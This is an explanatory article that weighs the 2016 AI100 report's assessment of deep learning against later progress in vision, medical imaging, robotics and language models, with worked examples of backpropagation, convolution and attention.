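# Deep learning's promise and limits as assessed in the 2016 AI100 report

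## What the 2016 report said about deep learning

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University programme in which a panel of experts assesses the state of artificial intelligence (AI) every five years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016, while deep learning was changing how computers recognise images and speech. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The panel named deep learning a leading research trend and credited it with large gains in perception. The panel also expected older AI methods to return once researchers ran into the limits of relying on deep learning alone.

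The idea for the study came from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a major scientific society for the field, Horvitz had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the panel's questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. The series' third and latest report is *AI Goes Mainstream*, which Smith (2026) summarised in November 2026 in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

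A panel of seventeen people, chaired by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote the 2016 report. It included AI researchers from universities and companies, and scholars of law, political science, policy and economics. AI100's Standing Committee, which oversees the study, asked the panel what advances AI might make over fifteen years, how these might affect daily life in a typical North American city, and what scientific, engineering and legal work they would require. Most of the report therefore covers eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare and employment. Deep learning comes up mainly in Section I, a short survey of the field that gives background for the rest.

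In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled that the organisers had expected to have several years to shape the project, but compressed the schedule within months because AI was entering daily life so quickly. (Barbara Grosz, of Harvard, chaired the Standing Committee.) Panel members chose their topics in online meetings, drafted sections during one full day of writing at the AAAI conference in February 2016, revised them, and settled the main messages in person that July. The haste also limited the panel's diversity. The preface to the report describes the panel as diverse in specialty and region, but Grosz and Stone conceded that it was less so than they would have liked, and that some readers had noticed.

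The report still reached a wide audience. Grosz and Stone listed coverage in the *New York Times* and on the BBC, requests to translate it, its use in AI classes, and its influence on workshops and reports sponsored by the White House science office. Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the February 2017 announcement of a national AI strategy. Because Grosz and Stone had run the project, their article is better evidence of the report's reach than of its quality.

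### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and adds up the results. It usually adjusts the sum before passing it on, for example by turning negative sums into zero. Without this kind of adjustment, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "bus".

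A network's weights typically start out random, and training adjusts them using labelled data, meaning examples to which people have attached the right answer. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the right answer as a single number, and the aim is to make that number small. The AI100 report defines backpropagation, short for "backward propagation of errors", in a footnote as a calculation of the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew a little. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

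A very small network with one input, one middle unit and one output has only two weights. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3. The middle unit computes 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is (3 − 5)² ÷ 2 = 2.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the input:

- The loss changes at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2 as the output grows, so a larger output would reduce it.
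- The second weight multiplies a middle value of 1, which gives it a gradient of −2 × 1 = −2.
- The first weight affects the output only by way of the second, so its gradient is −2 × 3 × 2 = −12.

Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of each gradient from its weight. With a fraction of 0.01, the second weight rises from 3 to 3.02 and the first from 0.5 to 0.62. The output is then 2 × 0.62 × 3.02, or about 3.74, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79. Real training repeats this step over huge numbers of examples, for networks with millions of weights. This is practical because a single backward pass computes all the gradients, reusing the results from each layer to compute those for the layer before it.

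### The passages on deep learning

Section I lists eleven "hot" areas of research, from large-scale machine learning to the Internet of Things. These areas were getting more attention "by one metric or another", but AI100's panel warned that they were not necessarily more important than others. Some had been out of favour in earlier years, and the panel thought other areas would probably return to favour too.

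The entry on deep learning is two sentences long. The panel wrote that computer vision had benefited most from the ability to train convolutional neural networks, and gave object recognition, video labelling and activity recognition as examples. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it can learn a pattern such as an edge once and detect it anywhere. The panel also wrote that deep learning had made "significant inroads" into other areas of perception, among which it counted audio, speech and natural language processing. The entry on language processing describes research turning towards systems that can hold a dialogue, but does not mention deep learning.

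In Section I, AI100's panel called computer vision the sub-area that deep learning had transformed most. A few years earlier, researchers had classified images mostly with support vector machines, an older technique that finds the best boundary between two classes of examples. The panel attributed the change to powerful computing, especially on graphics chips, large data sets from the internet, and refinements in the networks themselves. It cited results on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification.

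Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, had existed for decades without much practical success. The panel blamed problems of representation and scale, and wrote that deep learning had given the method a "shot in the arm", citing the Go program AlphaGo. It was less enthusiastic about robotics, where it wrote that the deep learning revolution was "only beginning". The panel saw no clear successes yet in neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on biological nerve cells, but thought that a larger wave might come once networks could train and run on such hardware.

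Section I closes with a page headed "Overall trends", where AI100's panel described how learning from data had displaced older approaches. Theorem proving and logic-based reasoning were getting less attention, partly because researchers still struggled to connect their symbols to the real world. Planning had suffered because it relied on modelling assumptions that realistic applications seldom satisfy. Vision systems built on physics, and traditional control and mapping in robotics, had largely given way to methods that learn from sensor data. Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, was also going out of favour, but the panel attributed this only to a "deluge of data" and deep learning's success. It named no technical fault in the approach, which makes Bayesian reasoning a natural candidate for a comeback.

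### The limits as checkable claims

Alongside this praise, the report makes four statements about what deep learning, or AI in general, could not do. Each is specific enough to compare with later events.

1. Section I, page 15, under computer vision: computers could do better than people on some visual classification tasks, and these were "narrowly defined".
2. Section I, page 15, under robotics: deep learning had scarcely begun to influence the field, in large part because large labelled data sets are far harder to acquire there.
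3. Overview, page 7: none of the approaches the panel considered suggested that a "general purpose" AI existed, and each application required years of focused research and its own careful construction.
4. Section I, page 17, under "Overall trends": some traditional forms of AI would re-emerge as practitioners came to realise the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches".

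Of these statements, only the one about the return of traditional AI is a forecast. Those about vision, robots and general-purpose AI describe the field in 2016, so later progress can make them outdated without showing that they were wrong at the time.

The report's wording also varies between sections. In the Overview, AI100's panel wrote that computers beat people at "some vision tasks", without saying that the tasks were narrow or that they all involved classification. In the transport chapter, the panel went further and predicted that sensing algorithms would soon exceed human performance in the capabilities needed for driving. For robotics, it suggested reinforcement learning as a way around the shortage of labels, because this method needs none. However, a robot that learns by trial and error must be able to explore without harming itself or anyone else.

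The Executive Summary is slightly softer than the Overview on general-purpose AI, because it states only that an application "typically" requires years of work. Two years later, Grosz and Stone were firmer, calling a general-purpose capability that could make any device more intelligent "science fiction". They argued that people assume a machine able to drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, but that the two activities need very different algorithms. This argument is easier to test than the label, because a single method that learned both tasks would count against it. The 2016 panel made a related assumption in Section III, where it expected AI to advance gradually, without sudden jumps in the techniques themselves.

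The word "purely" considerably narrows the forecast about traditional AI. End-to-end learning means training one network to go from raw input to final output. Older speech recognisers worked in stages that engineers built separately: one extracted features from the sound, another matched them to units of speech, and a third assembled words using a dictionary. An end-to-end recogniser replaces these stages with one network that turns recordings into text. A system that combines a neural network with a search procedure or a hand-built model is not purely end-to-end, so its success would support the panel's forecast. Appendix I, a short history of AI, describes AlphaGo as such a combination. The forecast gives no date, but the paragraph before it covers the next fifteen years, so it probably refers to about 2030.

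The panel never specified the limitations it expected to bring older methods back. This leaves the strong word "inevitable" without an argument and makes the forecast harder to judge, because one can check whether older methods came back, but not whether they did so for the reason the panel had in mind. The need for labelled data may be one such limitation, but AI100's panel raised it only for robotics and did not link it to the forecast. Appendix I includes a general caution that the focus on data-intensive methods, however important, had not yet proved "the solution to all problems". It also traces the field's recovery in the 1990s to the idea that "Good Old-Fashioned AI", built on symbols and logic, was inadequate as an end-to-end approach. Together, the two passages suggest that the panel distrusted any single method as a complete solution.

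The forecast does not seem to have been a priority for the panel. The main messages that the panel chose in July 2016 are printed in the margins of AI100's report. One is that AI systems are specialised, but none mentions deep learning, and the message beside the forecast is about the Internet of Things. The message most similar to the forecast is in Appendix I, where the panel wrote that building intelligence at any reasonable scale requires combining many different ideas. Grosz and Stone did not return to the forecast in 2018.

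### What Section I left out

Section I omits two weaknesses of neural networks that researchers were already studying. One is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. For example, adding the right faint pattern to a photograph of a school bus can make a network label it an ostrich. Researchers had been publishing on the problem since 2013, but it appears nowhere in the AI100 report. The nearest passage, in the chapter on transport, warns that hackers could exploit vulnerabilities in self-driving cars, which is a point about computer security in general. The omission matters for the claim about superhuman vision, because a high score on ordinary test photographs does not show how a network will perform on images designed to fool it.

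A deep network's decisions are also hard to explain. What the network has learned is spread across millions of weights, and no single weight shows the reason for a decision. On this subject, Section I only describes the field as moving towards systems that are "human-aware and trustworthy". In Section III, on policy, AI100's panel suggested that systems which explain their decisions may help to build trust and prevent drastic failures, but it treated explanation as a choice for designers and did not say that deep learning makes it hard. In the chapter on low-resource communities, the panel even wrote that AI programs are "inherently more easily audited than humans". That is plausible for a program that reasons in logical steps, since an auditor can follow them. With a deep network, an auditor can run thousands of test cases and look for patterns of unfair treatment, which nobody can do with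 a human official, but will still struggle to say why the network decided any one case as it did.

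## Images, medical scans and robots

The 2016 panel wrote that computers could beat people at some narrowly defined visual tasks, citing ImageNet. Convolutional networks had performed best on that test since 2012. Researchers were already trying them on medical scans and robots, where progress was slower.

### How a convolutional network recognises an image

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional network moves a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel's value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results.

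Suppose that a filter is two pixels wide and two high, with weights of −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column. Part of an image has two rows of four pixels, and the brightness values in both rows are 1, 1, 9 and 9, so a dark area meets a bright one in the middle. The filter fits in three positions:

| Position | Pixels covered (top row; bottom row) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
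| Left | 1, 1; 1, 1 | −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1, 9; 1, 9 | −1 + 9 − 1 + 9 | 16 |
| Right | 9, 9; 9, 9 | −9 + 9 − 9 + 9 | 0 |

The result is high only at the boundary, so this filter detects vertical edges where dark changes to bright. An edge from bright to dark would give −16, which the network would typically turn into zero, so another filter has to detect it. Applying one filter across the whole image produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A first layer usually contains dozens of filters, each with its own map.

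Many networks then shrink each map by keeping only the largest value in every small block. This saves computation and lets an edge shift by a pixel or so without changing the result much. The filters in the next layer cover all the shrunken maps, so they can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one at a corner. Each layer also draws on a wider area of the original image than the one before. After several layers, some units respond to wheels, eyes or fur, and the last layer turns these responses into a score for each label. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters, and training sets their weights through backpropagation.

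Reusing filters keeps the number of weights manageable. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a unit connected to all of them would need that many weights. A filter three pixels wide and three high needs only 27 weights, nine for each colour channel, however large the photograph is.

### ImageNet and its human baseline

In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, won in 2012. Its error was 16.4% without extra training data, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used older methods. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, when Microsoft's 152-layer ResNet won.

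People usually compare these results with a human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), who ran the contest, describes how two people took the test. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%. Computers beat the better score in 2015 and had narrowly beaten the worse one in 2013.

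People and networks also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the better annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog. In about a quarter, the annotator had not realised that the right category was on the list. These errors have more to do with unfamiliar labels than with poor eyesight, and a network trained on thousands of examples of each breed has an advantage. Networks had more trouble than people with small or thin objects and with photographs altered with colour filters. The panel's qualification "narrowly defined" was therefore well chosen, although the panel did not mention how few people the comparison was based on.

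### What computer vision still gets wrong

The best AI systems still match or beat the human baseline on ImageNet, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Most leading models now accept both images and text, so researchers can ask them open questions about a picture instead of having them choose from a fixed list of labels. On such questions, the models make mistakes that few people would.

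Reading an analog clock is a well-documented example. Alek Safar's ClockBench, released in September 2025, contains 180 clock designs. In its first round, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that the best model's median error was an hour, compared with three minutes for people. Stanford HAI put the top score at 50.6% in March 2026. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7% by September, with people at 90.7%. The best model's score had risen fivefold in a year. The human baseline is again thin, since the original one came from five people, but a high human score is to be expected because most adults can tell the time.

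More examples alone may not close the rest of the gap. In an experiment that Stanford HAI summarised, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar clock styles, but not on real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. The models seem to struggle to combine several visual details correctly.

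The clock results are compatible with superhuman scores on ImageNet because the two tests require different skills. "Analog clock" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a network can label a clock correctly by detecting a round dial with numbers, without locating the hands. To tell the time, a model must find both hands, work out which is shorter and measure their angles. ImageNet also allows five guesses, and its test photographs come from the same sources as its training photographs.

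Google DeepMind tested a wider range of simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, some with images and some in text alone. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when the models had to be right across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. Some of the drop from the single-try scores is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of answering each of four independent questions correctly gets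 all four right only about 89% of the time.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on a test by Kelly and colleagues, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. But the test exaggerates how often models misread ordinary pictures, because it uses only questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly and on which a failure would look absurd. The 73% is also a share of all errors, not an error rate, so it depends partly on how many questions include images.

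*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test built on pictures, supports the same conclusion. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts to perception, 41% to inferring things the picture does not show, such as earlier events or people's motives, and only 5% to faulty logic. Elorian, the company that built the test with Scale AI, gave examples in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). In one, three leading models were shown a library shelf with gaps between the books, and each answered in all three attempts that two more books would not fit. "Perception" here includes judgements of scale, geometry and alignment, so the result does not mean that models often fail to recognise objects such as books.

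AI models can now do some spatial tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models turn about 20 photographs of each apartment into a floor plan. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon tied the human score of 0.586 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, so people find the task difficult too.

### Medical scans

In its healthcare chapter, AI100's panel wrote that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology". It expected software to help with triage, which means sorting scans by urgency or risk, and with second-level checking of a radiologist's work. The panel admitted that slow progress in this area was surprising at first sight, because most scans are digital and large companies make the equipment. It offered several reasons:

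- Most hospitals had digitised their image archives only in the previous decade.
- Radiologists rarely need help telling a liver from a kidney. They have to judge whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer.
- Strict regulations govern such high-stakes judgements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been slow to approve new diagnostic software.
- Privacy rules made it hard to pool data between institutions, so only very large healthcare organisations could tackle the problem.
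- A radiologist would probably still have to look at every image, which limited what a hospital would gain by buying the software.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a much bolder forecast the same year. At a conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His argument was about accuracy at reading images. The panel also considered law, data and hospital economics, and its more cautious forecast has held up better.

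The strongest evidence comes from mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In a trial there called MASAI, software gave each examination a risk score and sent it to one radiologist, or to two if the risk was high. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

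The final results appeared in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared the rates of interval cancer. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Together with earlier analyses of the trial, the main results are:

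| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the earlier analyses, radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. Specificity did not change, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. However, some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many.

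The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some headlines implied. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* described a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it did.

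MASAI closely matches the panel's forecast of triage and second-level checking, with at least one radiologist still reading every scan. It partly addresses the panel's doubt about whether the software was worth buying. Because Swedish screening required two readers, the software could cut nearly half of the readings without removing the radiologist. A programme that uses only one reader, as is usual in the United States, has no second reading to cut. The trial covered only one country, one AI system and one narrow task.

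Employment figures count heavily against Hinton's advice. Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that radiologists' average pay had risen to $520,000. Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not about direction.

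A shortage of approved products does not explain this, because by Mousa's count the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, about three-quarters of all its cleared medical AI. The panel's complaint about slow regulators is therefore less convincing now than its other reasons. Most of these products check one type of scan for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist must be ready for anything that might appear. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and carry out procedures. One study that Mousa cited, of three hospitals in 2012, found that reading images took up only 36% of their time. Demand for scans has grown as well, so the software may be saving work even though employment has risen.

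### Robots

Hospitals and websites had large collections of images before deep learning arrived, but nobody had a comparable collection of robot movements. A photograph of a cup doesn't record the motor commands needed to pick it up. This is why the 2016 panel considered labelled data scarce in robotics and hoped that reinforcement learning would help.

Robots can also be trained in simulation. A computer can run thousands of copies of a virtual robot at once, and a virtual robot can fall over without breaking anything, which largely removes the panel's worry about safe exploration. But a simulator never matches reality exactly, so a policy (the learned rule that turns sensor readings into actions) may fail on a real machine. Engineers reduce this problem by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting during training, so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions that includes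 those of the real world. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The hand completed 60% of its attempts from scrambles that took 15 rotations to undo, and 20% from the hardest ones, which took 26. Reinforcement learning in simulation has worked especially well for walking robots, so the panel's hope was partly justified. It has been harder to apply to cloth, food and cluttered kitchens, which are difficult to simulate.

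Human demonstrations provide labels more directly. An operator steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands. The commands serve as labels, and the network learns to predict them from the images. Collecting this data takes a lot of work. Stanford HAI reported that the Chinese company AgiBot runs about 100 remotely operated humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day, which could yield as many as 1,700 robot-hours of data daily. Another weakness of copying is that a small mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one.

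A more recent approach, the vision-language-action model, starts with a model trained on images and text from the web and trains it further on robot demonstrations so that it can output movements. Its web training helps it recognize objects it may never have handled, such as a toy dinosaur. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that this approach raised the success rate in unfamiliar situations, including new objects and backgrounds, from 32% with its earlier RT-1 model to 62% with RT-2.

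In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence applied the same idea to unfamiliar homes with its model π0.5. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing household chores, a small fraction of the examples in the main training phase. The rest included web data and recordings from other kinds of robots, which partly made up for the shortage of household examples. After training in about 100 homes, the model performed almost as well in new rooms as a version trained in those rooms.

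Long household tasks remain difficult for robots. On RLBench, a simulated test of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in the results that Stanford HAI collected. The best team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which uses longer household activities, fully completed only 12.4% of its held-out test cases and met about 26% of the goals when partial success counted. Errors add up over a long task, so a robot with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps would finish all of them about 12% of the time. The BEHAVIOR homes were simulated, although the AI Index highlights describe the result as success in "real household tasks". The activities came from surveys about what people wanted robots to do, but a real kitchen could add problems that the simulator leaves out.

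Robots have done better where the work is repetitive. Figure AI's humanoid spent 11 months on a BMW production line in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Stanford HAI. AI100's panel expected new research on robot arms to become useful in homes "perhaps around 2025", while cost and unreliable hardware kept commercial robots to narrow uses. The Norwegian company 1X has since opened a waiting list for a $20,000 household robot and plans to start American deliveries in 2026.

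Self-driving cars have advanced furthest. In 2025, Waymo's cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, mostly in good weather and with people off-site who could step in. Driving mainly requires perceiving the surroundings and not touching anything, so it doesn't involve much of the difficulty of handling objects.

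## Language: from speech recognition to general-purpose models

By 2016 people had put an enormous amount of text online, while robotics still lacked data. The AI100 panel classed natural language processing as "machine perception", alongside computer vision, and mostly cited evidence about speech. Google had announced that people spoke 20% of their mobile queries, and recent demonstrations had shown that real-time translation was possible. The panel thought language processing was "quickly becoming a commodity" for widely spoken languages.

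The label "perception" suited speech recognition well because, like image classification, it turns a signal into an output with one right answer. In October 2016, a month after the report came out, Microsoft researchers announced an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded phone calls, about the same as the rate for professional transcribers. Translation and conversation differ because they have many acceptable answers and depend on meaning that may stretch over several sentences.

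### Translation before the transformer

The best neural translation systems of 2016 were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each word. In a design from 2014, one network read the whole source sentence and a second wrote the translation from the first network's final state. That state was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so it lost detail from long sentences.

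Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed a remedy the same year in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their system kept the state from every source word. For each word of the translation, it weighted those states differently and added them up, a method now known as attention. In September 2016, the month of the AI100 report, Google announced a translation system that combined attention with deep recurrent networks. By human ratings, it made about 60% fewer errors than Google's older phrase-based system on several language pairs.

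Attention did not make recurrent networks faster to train. The state after word 50 depends on the state after word 49, so a chip has to work through the sentence in order, even if it can do thousands of calculations at once. This limited how much text a network could learn from in a reasonable time.

### How attention works

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence, kept the attention and named the design the transformer. Each word enters it as a list of numbers, which the network multiplies by three learned grids of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Comparing one word's query with another word's key shows how relevant the second word is to the first. The second word's value holds the content it passes on.

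Take the phrase "muddy river bank", where "bank" could also mean a financial institution. Suppose the query for "bank" is (1, 2). To get the score for each word, the network multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in that word's key and adds the results. For "river", with a key of (1, 1), this gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which here is 30.19.

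| Word | Key | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | (4, 0) | (2.66, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (2, 2) | (0.49, 0.49) |

The last column adds up to (3.24, 0.49), which is the output for "bank". If the first number stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have gone from an even (2, 2) to a clear association with water. Real lists are much longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such a simple meaning. The transformer also divides each score by the square root of the key's length before applying softmax, which stops long lists from producing extreme weights.

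The network can do this for every word at the same time, because no word's result depends on another's. It runs several sets of queries, keys and values side by side, so different sets can pick up different relationships. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added numbers that mark each word's position. The main drawback is the amount of computation needed for long texts. A passage of 1,000 words needs a million scores in each set.

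*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reported a BLEU score of 28.4 for its larger transformer on a standard English-to-German translation test. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The previous best score, about 26.4, came from several networks working together. Training the larger transformer took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, less than a third of the estimate for the previous best system.

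### Learning from unlabelled text

A translation system still needs pairs of sentences that people have translated, but a language model needs only text, because its task is to predict the next word and the text already contains that word. After "The cat sat on the", the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. If the next word is "mat" and the network gave it a probability of 25%, the loss is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights.

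Nearly every word in a document provides an example like this, so a 1,000-word web page yields about 1,000 examples without anyone labelling them. (In practice, the models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) During training, the transformer blocks each position from attending to later words so that it cannot copy the answer, and it learns from all the positions at once.

Prediction can teach a network more than grammar. A network can better continue "The capital of Australia is" if it has stored the fact, and can better continue a page that gives sentences in French and then English if it can translate. In 2019 OpenAI found that its model GPT-2, which nobody had trained to summarise, would produce a summary if someone added "TL;DR:" after an article. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

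### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured how the loss falls as models grow. With enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N (mainly the network's weights) according to a simple rule:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. A hundredfold increase reduces the loss by about 30%, and halving it would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters. These gains are small for such large increases in size, but they were regular enough for a company to estimate the benefit of a much larger model before paying for it. The rule predicts only the loss, not which new skills a lower loss will bring.

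Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. With ten times the computing power, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should instead each grow by about 3.2 times for the same increase in computing power. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much computing power as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad exam-style test.

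### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested whether it could learn a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly without examples and 71.2% with them, which matched or beat systems trained specially for that test. With examples, it also added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got only about 80% of three-digit sums and 10% of five-digit sums right. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8, while the best specially trained system scored 89.0. One model could therefore attempt many tasks without being built separately for each, though specialised systems often did better.

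GPT-3 was also awkward to use. A model that predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on human-written answers. They then asked people to rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and trained another network to predict these rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

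Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The raters were about 40 contractors who agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, so their preferences are not a universal standard of a good answer. Training again used human labels, but in modest numbers. Each stage used at most tens of thousands of requests, compared with the 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet contest.

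On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way for conversation. It had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Research had moved on to dialogue, as the AI100 panel had expected. The panel had also written that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". That was true of the research, which had advanced in steps since 2014, but most users encountered the results all at once.

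### "Careful, unique construction" in 2026

Protein design is a hard test of the panel's claim that each application needs years of research and must be carefully built in its own way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and designers often look for one that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. Researchers have built specialised networks for this work, including RFdiffusion, which generates protein structures.

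In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models designing proteins with reasoning and code. The model first proposed how a designed protein might fit together with a target called IL-7Rα. It then wrote and ran a program to explore suitable shapes and amino acids, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026).

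In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because some of its targets were different. Success varied widely by target. oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target and one for another.

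The models had higher success rates when they redesigned parts of existing antibodies, which is probably easier because the starting molecules already bind. 凤凰网 reported that 128 of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies worked, and 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies still bound to their targets.

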